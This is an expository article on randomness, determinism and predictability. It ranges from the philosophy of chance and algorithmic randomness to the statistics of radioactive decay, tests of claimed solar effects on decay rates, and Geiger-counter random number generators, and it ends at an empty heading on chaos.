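# Randomness, determinism and predictability in physical processes

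## What do "random", "determined" and "predictable" mean?

Physicists and philosophers use the ideas of randomness, determinism and predictability to describe how physical processes unfold. Astronomers can predict the time of an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can predict when a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, will next click. Coin tosses, the weather a month from now and measurements on single atoms also seem to have random outcomes. For processes like these, the question is whether the outcome is open until it happens or people merely lack the knowledge to predict it.

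In ordinary speech, "random" covers several ideas. The English word goes back to an Old French word for rush and disorder, and "at random" once meant "at great speed". Lüthy and Palmerino trace this history in *Conceptual and Historical Reflections on Chance (and Related Concepts)* and suggest asking what a speaker wants to rule out by using such a word. Someone who calls the clicks of a counter random may mean that nothing earlier settled them, that nobody could have predicted them, or that they form no pattern. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

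### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The philosopher John Earman and the logician Richard Montague gave a version that is easier to check against a particular theory. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, a theory is deterministic if any two histories it allows that match at one time match at all times.

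The state has to be complete, which means it must cover more than the neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors one night because a bright star catches her eye. A month earlier the starlight was still outside the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system then would not have fixed what she did. If nothing travels faster than light, a description must cover a sphere one light-month in radius to fix what happens at its centre a month later, and all of space to fix the whole future.

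The best-known statement of the idea is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation, 1902) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace's model was astronomy, which had forecast the return of Halley's comet for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. He thought a molecule of air follows a path as definite as a planet's, and that the only difference comes from human ignorance.

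Laplace explained determinism by describing a perfect predictor, and people have often confused determinism with predictability since. Unlike determinism, predictability is relative to an observer. An outcome is predictable if a given observer, with given information and means, can know it beforehand, so it may be predictable for one observer and not for another.

A deterministic world can therefore be full of things that nobody in it can predict. Every real measurement has some error, and in chaotic systems a tiny error in the starting state grows exponentially. Limits on calculation can also prevent prediction. Paul Humphreys proved in 1978 that a theory can be deterministic even though no computer program could calculate the sequence of states its systems pass through, but it is unclear whether any real law of nature is like that.

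The world could also be predictable without being deterministic. Suppose the laws were deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, a particle appeared somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism would be false, but forecasts would be almost unaffected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism concludes that, for finite agents inside the world, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all".

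Undetermined processes also need not have probabilities. The philosopher of science John Norton described a ball at rest at the very top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there for ever, or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. The equations attach no probability to these options, and no proper probability distribution makes all the possible starting times equally likely. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a legitimate Newtonian system, but if it is, a world could be undetermined and still contain no chance.

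### Chance and credence

"Probability" can mean credence or chance. Credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Chance is an objective physical probability, which would have the same value even if nobody held any beliefs.

Laplace illustrated credence with three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who knows only this should give a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. If they learn that A holds white balls, the probability becomes 1/2, and if they learn that B does too, it becomes 1. The contents of C stay the same throughout. Laplace thought all probability depends in this way partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

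Chance, if it exists, is a property of a process, not of its result. A tossed coin may land heads by chance, whereas a coin placed heads up on a table does not show heads by chance, even though it ends up looking the same. Chance also applies to a single toss, even if the coin is never tossed again. Most philosophers hold that in a deterministic world every chance would be 0 or 1, because the past would already have settled every outcome. A minority, including Barry Loewer, argue that the best overall summary of a deterministic world could still include probabilities that count as chances.

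Whatever chances are, they ought to guide belief. The American philosopher David Lewis turned this into a rule, the Principal Principle, in a 1980 essay (Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* gives it as a formula, which in slightly plainer notation reads:

C(p | the chance of p is x, and E) = x

C is a reasonable person's initial credence, p is a proposition about the outcome, E is the rest of the evidence, and the upright bar means "given that". A person who knows that an atom has a 1/2 chance of decaying in the next hour should have a credence of 1/2 that it will. Information about the atom's past does not change this, because the chance already takes into account any bearing it has on the outcome. The rule applies only if E contains no information about the outcome that bypasses the chance,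 such as a reliable report from the future that the atom decayed.

The same principle explains how observed frequencies can be evidence about chances. Suppose that 100 tosses of a coin give 70 heads. Someone who follows the principle gives that exact sequence of results a probability about 3,700 times higher if the chance of heads is 0.7 than if it is 0.5, and should shift belief toward the 0.7 hypothesis. The chance is still not the same as the frequency, because a fair coin can produce any sequence.

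Philosophers who think that chances are just patterns in what actually happens face a technical problem. On their view, a million heads in a row would make the chance of heads close to 1. Yet a fair coin has a tiny positive chance of landing that way, so its chances give some probability to a future in which those chances would be different. Lewis and others responded with an amended rule, under which a person defers to the chance of the outcome given the evidence. For coins and atoms, the two versions of the rule hardly ever differ.

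### Chance processes and patternless sequences

A process is random if its outcomes come about by chance, whereas a sequence is random if it has no pattern, whatever produced it.

A chance process can produce an orderly sequence. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, and the probability of this, 1 in 1,048,576, is the same as for any other particular sequence of twenty results. A biased coin with a 0.9 chance of heads regularly produces sequences that are mostly heads, even though each toss is a matter of chance. Weather may behave similarly. If a wet day makes another wet day more likely, tomorrow's rain can still happen by chance even though wet and dry days clearly cluster in the record.

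The digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. A clearer example is a sequence that David Champernowne described in 1933, which joins the whole numbers in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) into 011011100… In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as every other block of the same length, as with a fair coin. Looking only at the preceding few digits gives no advantage in guessing the next one, although anyone who knows the rule can work out every digit.

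### Algorithmic randomness

Psychologists have found that people see order in random data and miss it in data that are not random. Mathematicians have therefore looked for a definition of randomness that does not rely on human judgment, and the result is algorithmic randomness. A sequence is algorithmically random if no short program can generate it and no computable test can single it out as special.

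The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string is random in this sense if its complexity is about equal to its own length, so that no description of it is much shorter than the string itself.

For example, a simple code can describe a string as a series of runs, using four binary digits for each run. The first digit gives the repeated symbol, and the other three give the number of repetitions in binary. Then 1101 means five 1s, and fourteen 1s in a row shrink to the eight digits 11111111. The same code lengthens the alternating string 1010 to sixteen digits. Another code could shorten long alternating strings, but no code can shorten every string. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ descriptions of 980 digits or fewer, so a given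 code can shorten fewer than one string in 500,000 by twenty digits or more. Nearly all long strings are therefore random, in the sense that they cannot be shortened much.

The record of a biased coin is an exception. About 2⁸⁷⁶ strings of 1,000 binary digits contain exactly 700 ones. A program can list them in order, so it needs only about 876 digits, plus some fixed instructions, to pick out any one of them. These lengths depend on the programming language, but Kolmogorov showed that in a suitable universal language the shortest program for a string is never longer than in any other language by more than a fixed amount, however long the string. That amount is negligible for a million tosses but not for twenty, so the definition can't firmly settle whether such a short string is random.

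No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose a million-digit program could. Then a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity is above two million. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have two million digits or fewer. But the longer program has only a little over a million digits, so it can't print a string of that complexity, and this contradiction shows that the million-digit program can't exist. The same argument works for a program of any length. Finding a shorter program for a string proves that the string is compressible, but there is no general method for proving that a string is incompressible. A record that no known compressor can shorten may therefore still come from a simple rule that nobody has found.

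The part of the definition about tests began with gambling. Richard von Mises, an Austrian mathematician, proposed that a sequence is random if no system for choosing when to bet can find a biased selection of its members, and the American logician Alonzo Church added that the system must be one a computer could follow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that this condition is too generous. Some sequences satisfy it even though the share of 1s, counted from the start, never drops below one half, so a gambler who always bet on 1 would never be behind.

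In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf removed the problem by requiring a random sequence to pass every computable test. At each stage n, a test flags a set of sequences, and the chance that a fair coin produces one of them is at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if every stage flags it, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. For instance, stage n could flag every sequence that starts with the same n digits as Champernowne's. A fair coin has a 1/2ⁿ chance of starting that way, so this is a legitimate test, and Champernowne's sequence fails it. Similar tests rule out the digits of pi and any other endless sequence that a program can produce. The tests must be computable because otherwise every sequence would fail a test built from its own digits, and no sequence would be random.

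Claus-Peter Schnorr later proved that an infinite sequence passes all of Martin-Löf's tests exactly when its opening stretches are all incompressible, given a suitable version of Kolmogorov complexity. This agreement between the two approaches is good evidence that the definition describes a real property, though mathematicians have other notions of a typical sequence that are not quite equivalent to it.

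### Randomness for an observer

Scientists call many things "random" that do not fit these definitions. Martin-Löf's definition covers only infinite sequences, and no real record is infinite. Biologists speak of random mating and statisticians of random samples without implying anything about incompressible strings or undetermined events. In *Randomness is Unpredictability*, Antony Eagle (2005) concluded that randomness fundamentally depends on what someone can predict.

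On Eagle's definition, an event is random for a predictor who uses a given theory if evidence about the present state does not change the probability that the theory alone gives the event. In a well-known experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a woman claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and the experimenter gives her eight cups, four of each kind. The order must be random for her but not for the experimenter, who has to know it to score the answers. Eagle adds that perhaps nothing would be random for Laplace's intelligence, while almost everything is random for a fungus.

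That seems to make randomness depend on an individual's incompetence. Timothy Williamson raised the case of a chess player who loses every game to a much stronger opponent and can never foresee the opponent's moves, which are surely not random. Eagle answers that the relevant predictor is a community with its best available theory, and that the opponent belongs to this community and knows what the moves are for. Randomness therefore depends on the limits of what people of that kind could predict, which one player's ignorance does not set.

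Eagle's account was meant for the use of "random" in deterministic settings, and it works well there. For the same reason, it cannot show whether anything fixes the clicks of a counter, since a process could be as random as possible for human beings and still be determined in every detail. A chance process can also be partly predictable. With the wet and dry days, each day's weather may come about by chance, but yesterday's weather still helps to forecast it.

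### Chance in quantum theory

The best candidates for real chances come from quantum theory, the physics of atoms and particles. It describes a system by a quantum state, which gives a number, called an amplitude, for each possible result of any measurement. Measuring an electron's spin along some direction always gives "up" or "down", so the state has two amplitudes, a and b. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. This change is deterministic because the state at one time fixes the state later.

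Probabilities enter when someone makes a measurement. The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, gives the probability of each result as the square of the size of its amplitude. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the probability of "up" is 0.36 and that of "down" is 0.64, which add up to 1. An electron whose spin is definite along one axis has amplitudes of equal size for a measurement along a perpendicular axis, so each result has a probability of 1/2. According to the textbook account, the state then jumps to match the result, which physicists call collapse, and immediately repeating the measurement gives the same answer. For radioactive decay, the Born rule gives the probability that a nucleus decays within a certain time, but not the moment when it will decay.

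This alone does not show that the world is undetermined. Quantum theory has no exact definition of a measurement, and physicists disagree about whether collapse really happens. The theory is deterministic if the state always follows the Schrödinger equation and describes the physical system completely, but not if collapse is a real and random event.

### What exactly is being predicted, and by whom

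Totals can be nearly certain even when single outcomes are a matter of chance. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will fall within 1,500 of half a million about 99.7 per cent of the time, but this forecast does not help predict the next toss. Rate prediction means forecasting how many events will occur on average, while single-event prediction means forecasting when or how one particular event will occur. A physicist with a lump of radium can predict its decay rate extremely well, because the lump contains a vast number of atoms, but cannot usefully predict which atom will decay next.

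The phrase "predictable in principle" also doesn't specify whether the predictor is inside or outside the universe. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish an external observer, who is not part of the universe, from an embedded one, who is. They argue that determinism implies that an external observer could, in principle, predict every future state, but not that an embedded observer could. The embedded observer faces limits beyond a lack of information, partly because its own predictions are among the events it has to predict. Laplace's intelligence is an external observer because it knows the state of the universe without interacting with it, whereas a physicist has to measure that state.

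## How much of background radiation can already be predicted?

Background radiation is the low level of ionising radiation, energetic enough to knock electrons out of atoms, that is present everywhere on Earth. Physicists can model its average rate at a given place because it depends on measurable factors such as rock, altitude and weather. Nobody can predict the individual clicks of a radiation counter, but probability theory describes very precisely how the number of clicks varies around the average.

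### What it consists of

UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation, estimates that natural sources give the average person about 3.0 millisieverts a year. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for harm to the body.) Its earlier estimate was 2.4. ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026) attributes the increase to more data and better calculation, not to a real rise in dose.

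The news site mts.kg gives the committee's breakdown. About 1.8 millisieverts come from breathing radon and thoron, radioactive gases that seep out of the ground, along with the atoms they decay into. Food and water add 0.5 by leaving radioactive potassium and other elements in the body. Rocks and soil add 0.4 from outside the body, and cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, add 0.3.

Sources of background radiation contribute to a Geiger counter's clicks in different proportions than to a person's dose. Most of the dose from radon comes from alpha particles released inside the lungs, and alpha particles cannot get through the wall of most counters. A counter on a table mainly detects gamma rays from the ground and the building, and muons, which are similar to electrons but heavier and form high in the air from cosmic rays.

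### Modelling the average rate

Geology determines much of the local background level. Tchorz-Trzeciakiewicz and Kamińska (2025), in *Variations in gamma radiation and alpha-emitting radionuclides*, compared gamma radiation at nine stations in Poland. It averaged more than 100 nanosieverts an hour at Zakopane and Lesko, in the mountains on sandstone and clay slate, and less than 80 at Świnoujście, a port on young sediments that contain little uranium or thorium.

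Cosmic ray levels depend mainly on altitude, because air absorbs most of the particles. The Earth's magnetic field also turns many of them away, most effectively near the equator. Sato (2015), in *Analytical Model for Estimating Terrestrial Cosmic Ray Fluxes Nearly Anytime and Anywhere*, simulated the showers of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere, which took about two months on 64 processors. Sato then fitted formulas to the results. Anyone can now use these to calculate cosmic ray fluxes immediately from the mass of air overhead, the strength of the magnetic shielding and an index of solar activity.

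Sato (2016), in *Evaluation of World Population-Weighted Effective Dose due to Cosmic Ray Exposure*, reported that the formulas mostly agree to within 10 per cent with dose rates measured at 24 places. The calculated rate runs from 26.8 nanograys an hour on Car Nicobar, an island in the Indian Ocean, to 502 near the top of Mount Everest. (The gray measures absorbed energy.) Over the roughly eleven-year solar cycle, the world's average dose from cosmic rays changes by about 15 per cent. It is lowest when the Sun is most active, because the solar wind's magnetic field then keeps out more particles.

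Air pressure matters because high pressure means more air overhead. For a neutron monitor, an instrument that counts the neutrons cosmic rays produce, the count N at pressure p is roughly

N = N₀ e^(−β(p − p₀))

where N₀ is the count at a reference pressure p₀. *Neutron monitors and muon detectors for solar modulation studies* (2014) gives β as about 0.72 per cent per hectopascal for a station in Athens, so an ordinary pressure change of 20 hectopascals alters the count by about 13 per cent. Muons respond less. *The Physics Behind the CosmicWatch Desktop Muon Detectors* (2019) gives a fall of 0.141 per cent per hectopascal, measured over 24.8 days with small detectors, and *Analysis of cosmic rays' atmospheric effects and their relationships to cutoff rigidity* (2019) gives 0.10 to 0.16 per cent for a network of larger ones.

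The Sun can also cut the rate within hours. When a solar eruption sends magnetised gas past the Earth, the gas shields the planet from cosmic rays, causing a drop called a Forbush decrease. *Analysis of 42 years of Cosmic Ray Measurements by the Neutron Monitor* (2025) describes drops of 10 to 20 per cent at Lomnický štít, a mountain observatory in Slovakia. In one storm, the gas arrived at 17:05 Universal Time on 10 May 2024, and by around midnight neutron monitor counts had fallen by 15 per cent or more, according to *The Solar and Geomagnetic Storms in May 2024* (2024). *On the features of great Forbush effect during May 2024* (Abunina, Shlyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a calculated fall of 15.7 per cent for particles in one energy range. The solar cycle can't be used to predict the dates of such storms, but telescopes usually show the eruption a day or more before the gas arrives. Individual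 cosmic rays arrive without such warning because they travel at almost the speed of light.

Rain raises the gamma level near the ground for three or four hours. Radon in the air decays into radioactive lead and bismuth, which stick to dust, and the raindrops bring the dust down. The lead and bismuth have half-lives of about 27 and 20 minutes, so the extra radiation soon fades. The link is close enough that *Rainfall Intensity and Quantity Estimation Method Based on Gamma-Dose Rate Monitoring* uses radiation to estimate rainfall.

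At a monitoring station in Bilbao, rain sometimes pushed the reading past the alarm threshold. *Calculation of the Increase in Dose Rate Due to Precipitation* (Alegría, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) presents a model to predict these increases. The model uses the height of the cloud base and the rain recorded every ten minutes to calculate how much lead and bismuth the drops collect, then tracks the radioactivity in the film of water around the detector. The researchers analysed 50 spells of rain and describe five in detail. In those five, the correlation between calculated and measured increases ranged from 0.70 to 0.99. In one of them, it rose from 0.92 to 0.97 when the researchers assumed that a blocked drain had left water standing on the detector's roof.

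The model needs rainfall as an input, so a forecast of tomorrow's radiation can be no better than the forecast of tomorrow's rain. Radiation is also hard to predict in dry weather. Tchorz-Trzeciakiewicz and Kamińska found that gamma levels fell after sunrise and rose after sunset at only two of their nine stations, although this daily pattern is expected because cool, still night air traps radon near the ground.

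### The exponential law

All these models predict rates. Relating a rate to detector clicks requires a law for the decay of single nuclei, the cores of atoms.

Each kind of unstable nucleus has a decay constant, λ, which is the probability per unit time that it decays. In a very short time dt, a nucleus that still exists decays with probability λ dt. Let S(t) be the probability that it survives until time t. To survive until t + dt, it has to survive until t and then not decay during dt, so

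S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − λ dt)

This means that dS/dt = −λS. Since S is 1 at the start, the solution is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

On average, a large sample shrinks in the same proportion. The half-life, the time at which S reaches one half, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. Sodium-22, for example, has a half-life of 2.6 years, so each nucleus has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of decaying in the next day.

The derivation assumes that λ does not depend on the nucleus's age, an idea that the Austrian physicist Egon von Schweidler proposed in 1905. A sodium-22 nucleus that has already lasted twenty years has the same 1-in-1,400 chance of decaying in the next day as one made this morning. By contrast, a ninety-year-old person is much more likely to die within a year than a thirty-year-old.

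### How many clicks, and how long a silence

Suppose that N nuclei lie near a counter and that each independently has a tiny probability μ/N of causing a click during some interval. The average number of clicks is then μ. The probability of no clicks is (1 − μ/N)^N, which approaches e^(−μ) when N is large. For exactly k clicks, there are about N^k/k! ways to choose the nuclei responsible, and each choice has a probability of about (μ/N)^k e^(−μ). The Ns cancel, which leaves the Poisson distribution:

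P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ)/k!

The typical scatter around the average, the standard deviation, is √μ.

Cosmic rays also arrive almost independently of one another, and adding independent Poisson processes gives another Poisson process with the combined rate. Clicks from the mixture of sources around a counter are therefore still nearly Poisson, with small exceptions. For example, one nucleus in radon's decay chain turns into another that usually lasts less than a thousandth of a second, so two clicks can come almost together.

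A counter that averages 30 clicks a minute averages 5 in ten seconds, so the chance of no clicks in a given ten seconds is e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent. An hour contains about 1,800 gaps between clicks, and about twelve of them will last longer than ten seconds. The hourly total is much steadier, with a mean of 1,800 and a standard deviation of about 42, so roughly 95 hours in 100 will have between 1,715 and 1,885 clicks.

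The average wait for the next click is two seconds at any moment, whether the last one came just now or ten seconds ago, so a long silence doesn't make a click "due". If the rate is uncertain, the expected wait after a long silence is if anything longer, because the silence is slight evidence that the rate has dropped or that the counter has broken.

### Why some nuclei last longer than others

The exponential law does not give the value of the decay constant λ. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, showed how to calculate it from quantum theory for alpha decay, in which a heavy nucleus emits a particle made of two protons and two neutrons.

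The nuclear force holds the alpha particle in, while outside the nucleus electric repulsion pushes it away. Between them the two forces make a barrier. In uranium-238 the barrier is more than 20 million electronvolts high, but the particle comes out with only about 4.2 million, so by Newton's mechanics it could never escape. In quantum theory, the wave that describes the particle does not stop at the barrier. It dies away inside the barrier and continues, very faintly, on the other side. Physicists call this tunnelling. The probability of getting through at one attempt is roughly

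T = e^(−2G), with G = (1/ħ) ∫ √(2m(V(r) − E)) dr

Here m is the particle's mass, E its energy, V(r) the height of the barrier at distance r from the centre, and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. The integral covers the part of the barrier higher than E. Multiplying T by the number of times a second the particle hits the barrier, about 10²¹ in a simple model, gives λ.

Because G is in an exponent, small changes in the alpha particle's energy change the half-life enormously. An alpha particle from polonium-214 has an energy of 7.7 million electronvolts, nearly twice that of one from uranium-238. The half-life of uranium-238 is 4.5 billion years, and that of polonium-214 is less than a fifth of a millisecond, a ratio of about 10²¹. A single formula explains this range, but simple versions of the calculation often miss by a factor of several, so laboratories still measure the half-lives they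 need to know precisely.

The calculation gives a half-life but not when a particular nucleus will decay, because it starts from the quantum state, which is the same for every uranium-238 nucleus in its lowest energy state. One nucleus may decay this afternoon and another ten billion years from now, and nothing in the theory distinguishes them beforehand, though a hidden variable outside the theory might.

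Quantum theory also implies that the exponential decay law is not quite exact. For sodium-22, the deviations should appear only within about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds of the nucleus's formation or after very many half-lives, so they do not affect ordinary measurements.

### Tests for memory in the clicks

Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger carried out the classic test of whether radioactive decay follows the Poisson distribution in 1910. They counted the flashes that alpha particles from polonium made on a screen in 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds. The average was 3.87 flashes per interval. For that average, the Poisson distribution predicts about 54 intervals with no flash and 508 with four flashes, and they counted 57 and 532. The worst mismatch was at eight flashes, with 45 intervals against a prediction of 68. If the distribution is correct, chance would produce an overall fit at least this bad about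 one time in six, so the result gives no good reason to doubt it.

This kind of test ignores the order of the counts. Sorting Rutherford and Geiger's intervals from the lowest count to the highest would make the sequence very easy to predict but leave the table unchanged. Silverman and Strange (2000) tested the order in *Experimental tests for randomness of quantum decay examined as a Markov process*. They recorded four kinds of decay over long runs of intervals and noted only whether each count was odd or even. If the nuclei decay independently, an odd count should follow an odd count as often as it follows an even one. The two probabilities agreed to within about 1 part in 1,000.

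The Russian biophysicist Simon Shnoll and colleagues had reported that the shapes of decay-count graphs recurred daily and monthly, and had suggested a "cosmogenic force" as the cause. To test this claim, Silverman and Strange (2009), in *Search for correlated fluctuations in the β+ decay of Na-22*, counted sodium-22 decays for 167 hours in nearly 1.4 million consecutive intervals of 0.44 seconds. They searched the record for regular cycles at 687,847 frequencies. Chance alone would produce a cycle as strong as the strongest they found in one out of five such searches. By adding artificial cycles to simulated data, they showed that they would have detected a cycle that changed the decay rate by more than about 0.3 per cent.

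Silverman and Strange could also explain one of the reported patterns, in which graphs drawn in layers repeatedly showed the same bumps. Each layer included all the data from the layers beneath it, so a chance bump in the early data reappeared in every later layer. The two physicists found the same recurring bumps when they plotted simulated random counts this way, but not when each layer had its own data.

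The simulated counts came from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program. Good generators can pass tests like these, just as the digits of pi look patternless. The tests rule out only patterns of the types they look for, above a certain size. Predicting decays would require finding a smaller pattern or one of another type.

### The dispute about the Sun

The best-known claim that decay rates vary came from Jenkins, Fischbach and colleagues at Purdue University. Their 2008 paper, *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance*, reanalysed old records of silicon-32 decay at Brookhaven National Laboratory and radium-226 decay at the PTB, Germany's national measurement institute. Both records showed a yearly cycle of around 0.1 per cent. The Earth is about 3 per cent closer to the Sun in January than in July, and the group suggested that solar neutrinos,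 particles that pass through nearly everything, might affect the nuclei. They proposed tests with samples on spacecraft and near nuclear reactors.

A yearly cycle in decay measurements is ambiguous evidence of an effect from the Sun, because temperature and humidity also vary over the year. Norman and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence against correlations between nuclear decay rates and Earth-Sun distance*, found no such cycle in six other kinds of nucleus, with upper limits between 0.004 and 0.06 per cent. When they divided the count rate of europium-154 by that of radium-226, the yearly cycle disappeared. This would happen if the detector changed with the seasons, but also if the Sun affected both nuclei equally. They also cited Peter Cooper's analysis of the plutonium generator on the Cassini spacecraft, which found no sign that the generator's power depended on its distance from the Sun.

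The largest test of whether the sun affects radioactive decay used more than 60 series of measurements from 14 of the laboratories that maintain the world's radioactivity standards. The series lasted from 200 days to four decades. For *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants* (2016), Pommé, Stroh and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each series, averaged the deviations from the curve by time of year, and fitted a yearly wave to those averages. In the most stable series, the wave's amplitude was at most 0.0006 to 0.008 per cent.

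They also traced the larger yearly waves in other series to the instruments. The Belgian laboratory SCK measured americium-241 and europium-152 with eight detectors. The yearly wave for europium was 0.006 per cent on one detector and 0.161 per cent on another, and the wave for americium was large on the same detectors as the wave for europium. If the Sun were responsible, the size of the wave should have depended on the nucleus, not on the detector. In the PTB's radium record, the wave did not peak when the Earth was nearest the Sun, and it shrank from 0.083 to 0.016 per cent after the institute replaced the instrument that measured the current.

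Pommé and Pelczar (2022), in *Neutrino-Induced Decay*, traced several of the remaining anomalies to the weather. Beta particles, the electrons that some nuclei emit, lose energy in air, and detectors respond differently as temperature and humidity change. In a chlorine-36 series from Ohio, outdoor humidity accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation. The original Brookhaven team had suspected temperature and humidity.

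Proponents of varying decay rates consider the question still open. McDuffie, Fischbach and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalies in Radioactive Decay Rates*, list experiments that found variations and others that did not, and describe good work on both sides. They argue that some kinds of nucleus may respond to an outside influence while others do not, and that anyone who attributes the observed variations to environmental effects has to reproduce them convincingly. They concede that no quantitative theory explains the effect.

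Different sensitivities could explain why caesium varies less than silicon, but not why the same nucleus varies in one laboratory and stays steady in another. Their table lists radium-226, cobalt-60 and strontium-90 among both the nuclei that vary and those that stay steady. Peter Sturrock, another advocate, has given up the idea that neutrinos change the decay rate and now proposes that they affect the direction of the emitted radiation. In response, Pommé and Pelczar measured a radium source hourly for 5.7 days and found no daily cycle within 0.011 per cent.

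Other reported anomalies have not been confirmed either. The decay of manganese-54 had been reported to vary with solar activity, but *Search for anomalies in the decay of radioactive Mn-54* (2016) reports no deviation over 3.6 half-lives of measurements, with a sensitivity of about 1 part in 10,000. Alexander Parkhomov reported almost daily bursts of extra decays in samples at the focus of a mirror aimed at a clear sky. Egorov and Alekseev repeated the experiment in *Independent check of sporadic beta decay anomalies reported earlier by Parkhomov* (2025) and found no such effect in about 50 days of data.

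The evidence is strongly against a solar influence of the claimed size. Even if it were real, it would only improve predictions of the rate. The expected count for the counter in the earlier example would change from 1,800 to 1,802 clicks in a certain hour, but the time of the next click would remain unpredictable.

### Random bits from a Geiger counter

Nobody can predict the gaps between clicks, so engineers use them to make random numbers. *True Random Number Sequences from Gamma-Decay Using Four Extraction Methods* (Patuleanu, Marton and colleagues, 2017) describes a method adapted from John Walker's HotBits, a website that supplied random numbers from a radioactive source. The device times two consecutive gaps and records a 1 if the first is longer or a 0 if the second is longer. It ignores equal gaps, which are very rare.

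At a constant rate λ, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t is e^(−λt). The probability that the second gap is longer than the first is therefore

∫ λe^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dt = 1/2

with t, the length of the first gap, running from zero to infinity. The rate cancels out, so the builder does not even need to know it. A counter with 30 clicks a minute yields about 15 bits a minute, and a 256-bit encryption key takes some 17 minutes.

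The device should use each gap in only one comparison. Suppose it compared the first gap with the second and then the second with the third. If the second gap is longer than the first, it is probably long, so the third will probably be shorter. Two rises in a row would then happen one time in six instead of one in four, and someone who knew the last bit could guess the next correctly two times in three.

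Drift in the rate also biases the bits. If the rate is λ₁ during the first gap and λ₂ during the second, the probability of a 1 is λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). If rain raises the rate by 10 per cent over ten minutes, the rate rises by about 0.03 per cent during a two-second gap, and the chance of a 1 becomes about 50.008 per cent. A slowly fading source makes a 1 very slightly less likely than a 0. Patuleanu and colleagues suggest reversing the rule at intervals so that these biases cancel.

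Dead time is harder to remove. After each pulse, a Geiger tube cannot register another particle for roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. The exact time depends on how far the tube had recovered from the pulse before, so neighbouring gaps are not quite independent. A constant dead time would lengthen both gaps equally and leave the comparison unchanged. At 30 clicks a minute, the effect hardly matters, because only about one particle in 20,000 arrives during the dead time. At 1,000 clicks a second, about one in ten does. Dead time also makes counts more regular than a Poisson process would, which affects methods that use the number of clicks in a fixed time. A randomness extractor, which shortens a flawed string of bits into a nearly perfect one, can correct the remaining flaws.

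The output of a good random number generator based on radioactive decay is unpredictable even to someone who has the device's full plans, because the plans do not contain the decay times. But once the device has generated the bits, anyone who can read its memory knows them. The operators of HotBits, for example, knew the numbers they sent to users.

### The cosmic microwave background

The cosmic microwave background is faint light left over from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Despite the similar name, it is not the background radiation that a Geiger counter detects, because it is far too weak to ionise atoms. Its temperature is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero across the whole sky and differs by around one part in 100,000 between one patch and another.

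Cosmologists break the pattern of warm and cold patches down into standard waves on a sphere, much as one can break a chord down into notes. Each wave has a whole number ℓ, and its patches are about 180/ℓ degrees across. There are 2ℓ + 1 waves for each ℓ, each with a positive or negative strength. The standard theory treats every strength as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. It predicts the width of the bell curve for each ℓ from six adjustable numbers, such as the density of ordinary matter. The widths estimated from the Planck satellite's measurements closely match the predicted ones, including a peak for patches about one degree across.

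The theory predicts how many patches of each size to expect and how strong they should be, but not whether the patch behind a particular star is warm or cold. These predictions can be checked against only one sky. For ℓ = 2, that sky provides only five strengths to measure, so the measured spread can easily differ from the theoretical one by 60 per cent through chance alone. For ℓ = 1,000 it provides 2,001, and the uncertainty falls to about 3 per cent. Better telescopes cannot reduce this uncertainty.

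Nobody could have known the temperature of a given patch of the cosmic microwave background before astronomers mapped it, but anyone can now look it up in the maps the European Space Agency has published from its Planck satellite. The pattern changes so slowly that this year's map is also a detailed forecast of next year's sky. Astronomers still can't predict the arrival of each new photon, or particle of light, at a telescope. No theory could have predicted the digits of a secret key made from Planck's map, but anyone who guessed where they came from could copy them.

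## Are coin tosses, roulette and weather random or only hard to predict?

Newton's laws describe the motion of coins, roulette balls and air very well, because they are all far larger than single atoms. Someone who knew exactly how a coin left the thumb could calculate how it would land. Prediction is difficult because a small difference at the start can change the result. The size of the difference that matters varies greatly between processes. A change of a few per cent in a coin's speed is enough, while the weather several weeks ahead may depend on motions too small for any instrument to measure.

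### Chaos and the prediction horizon

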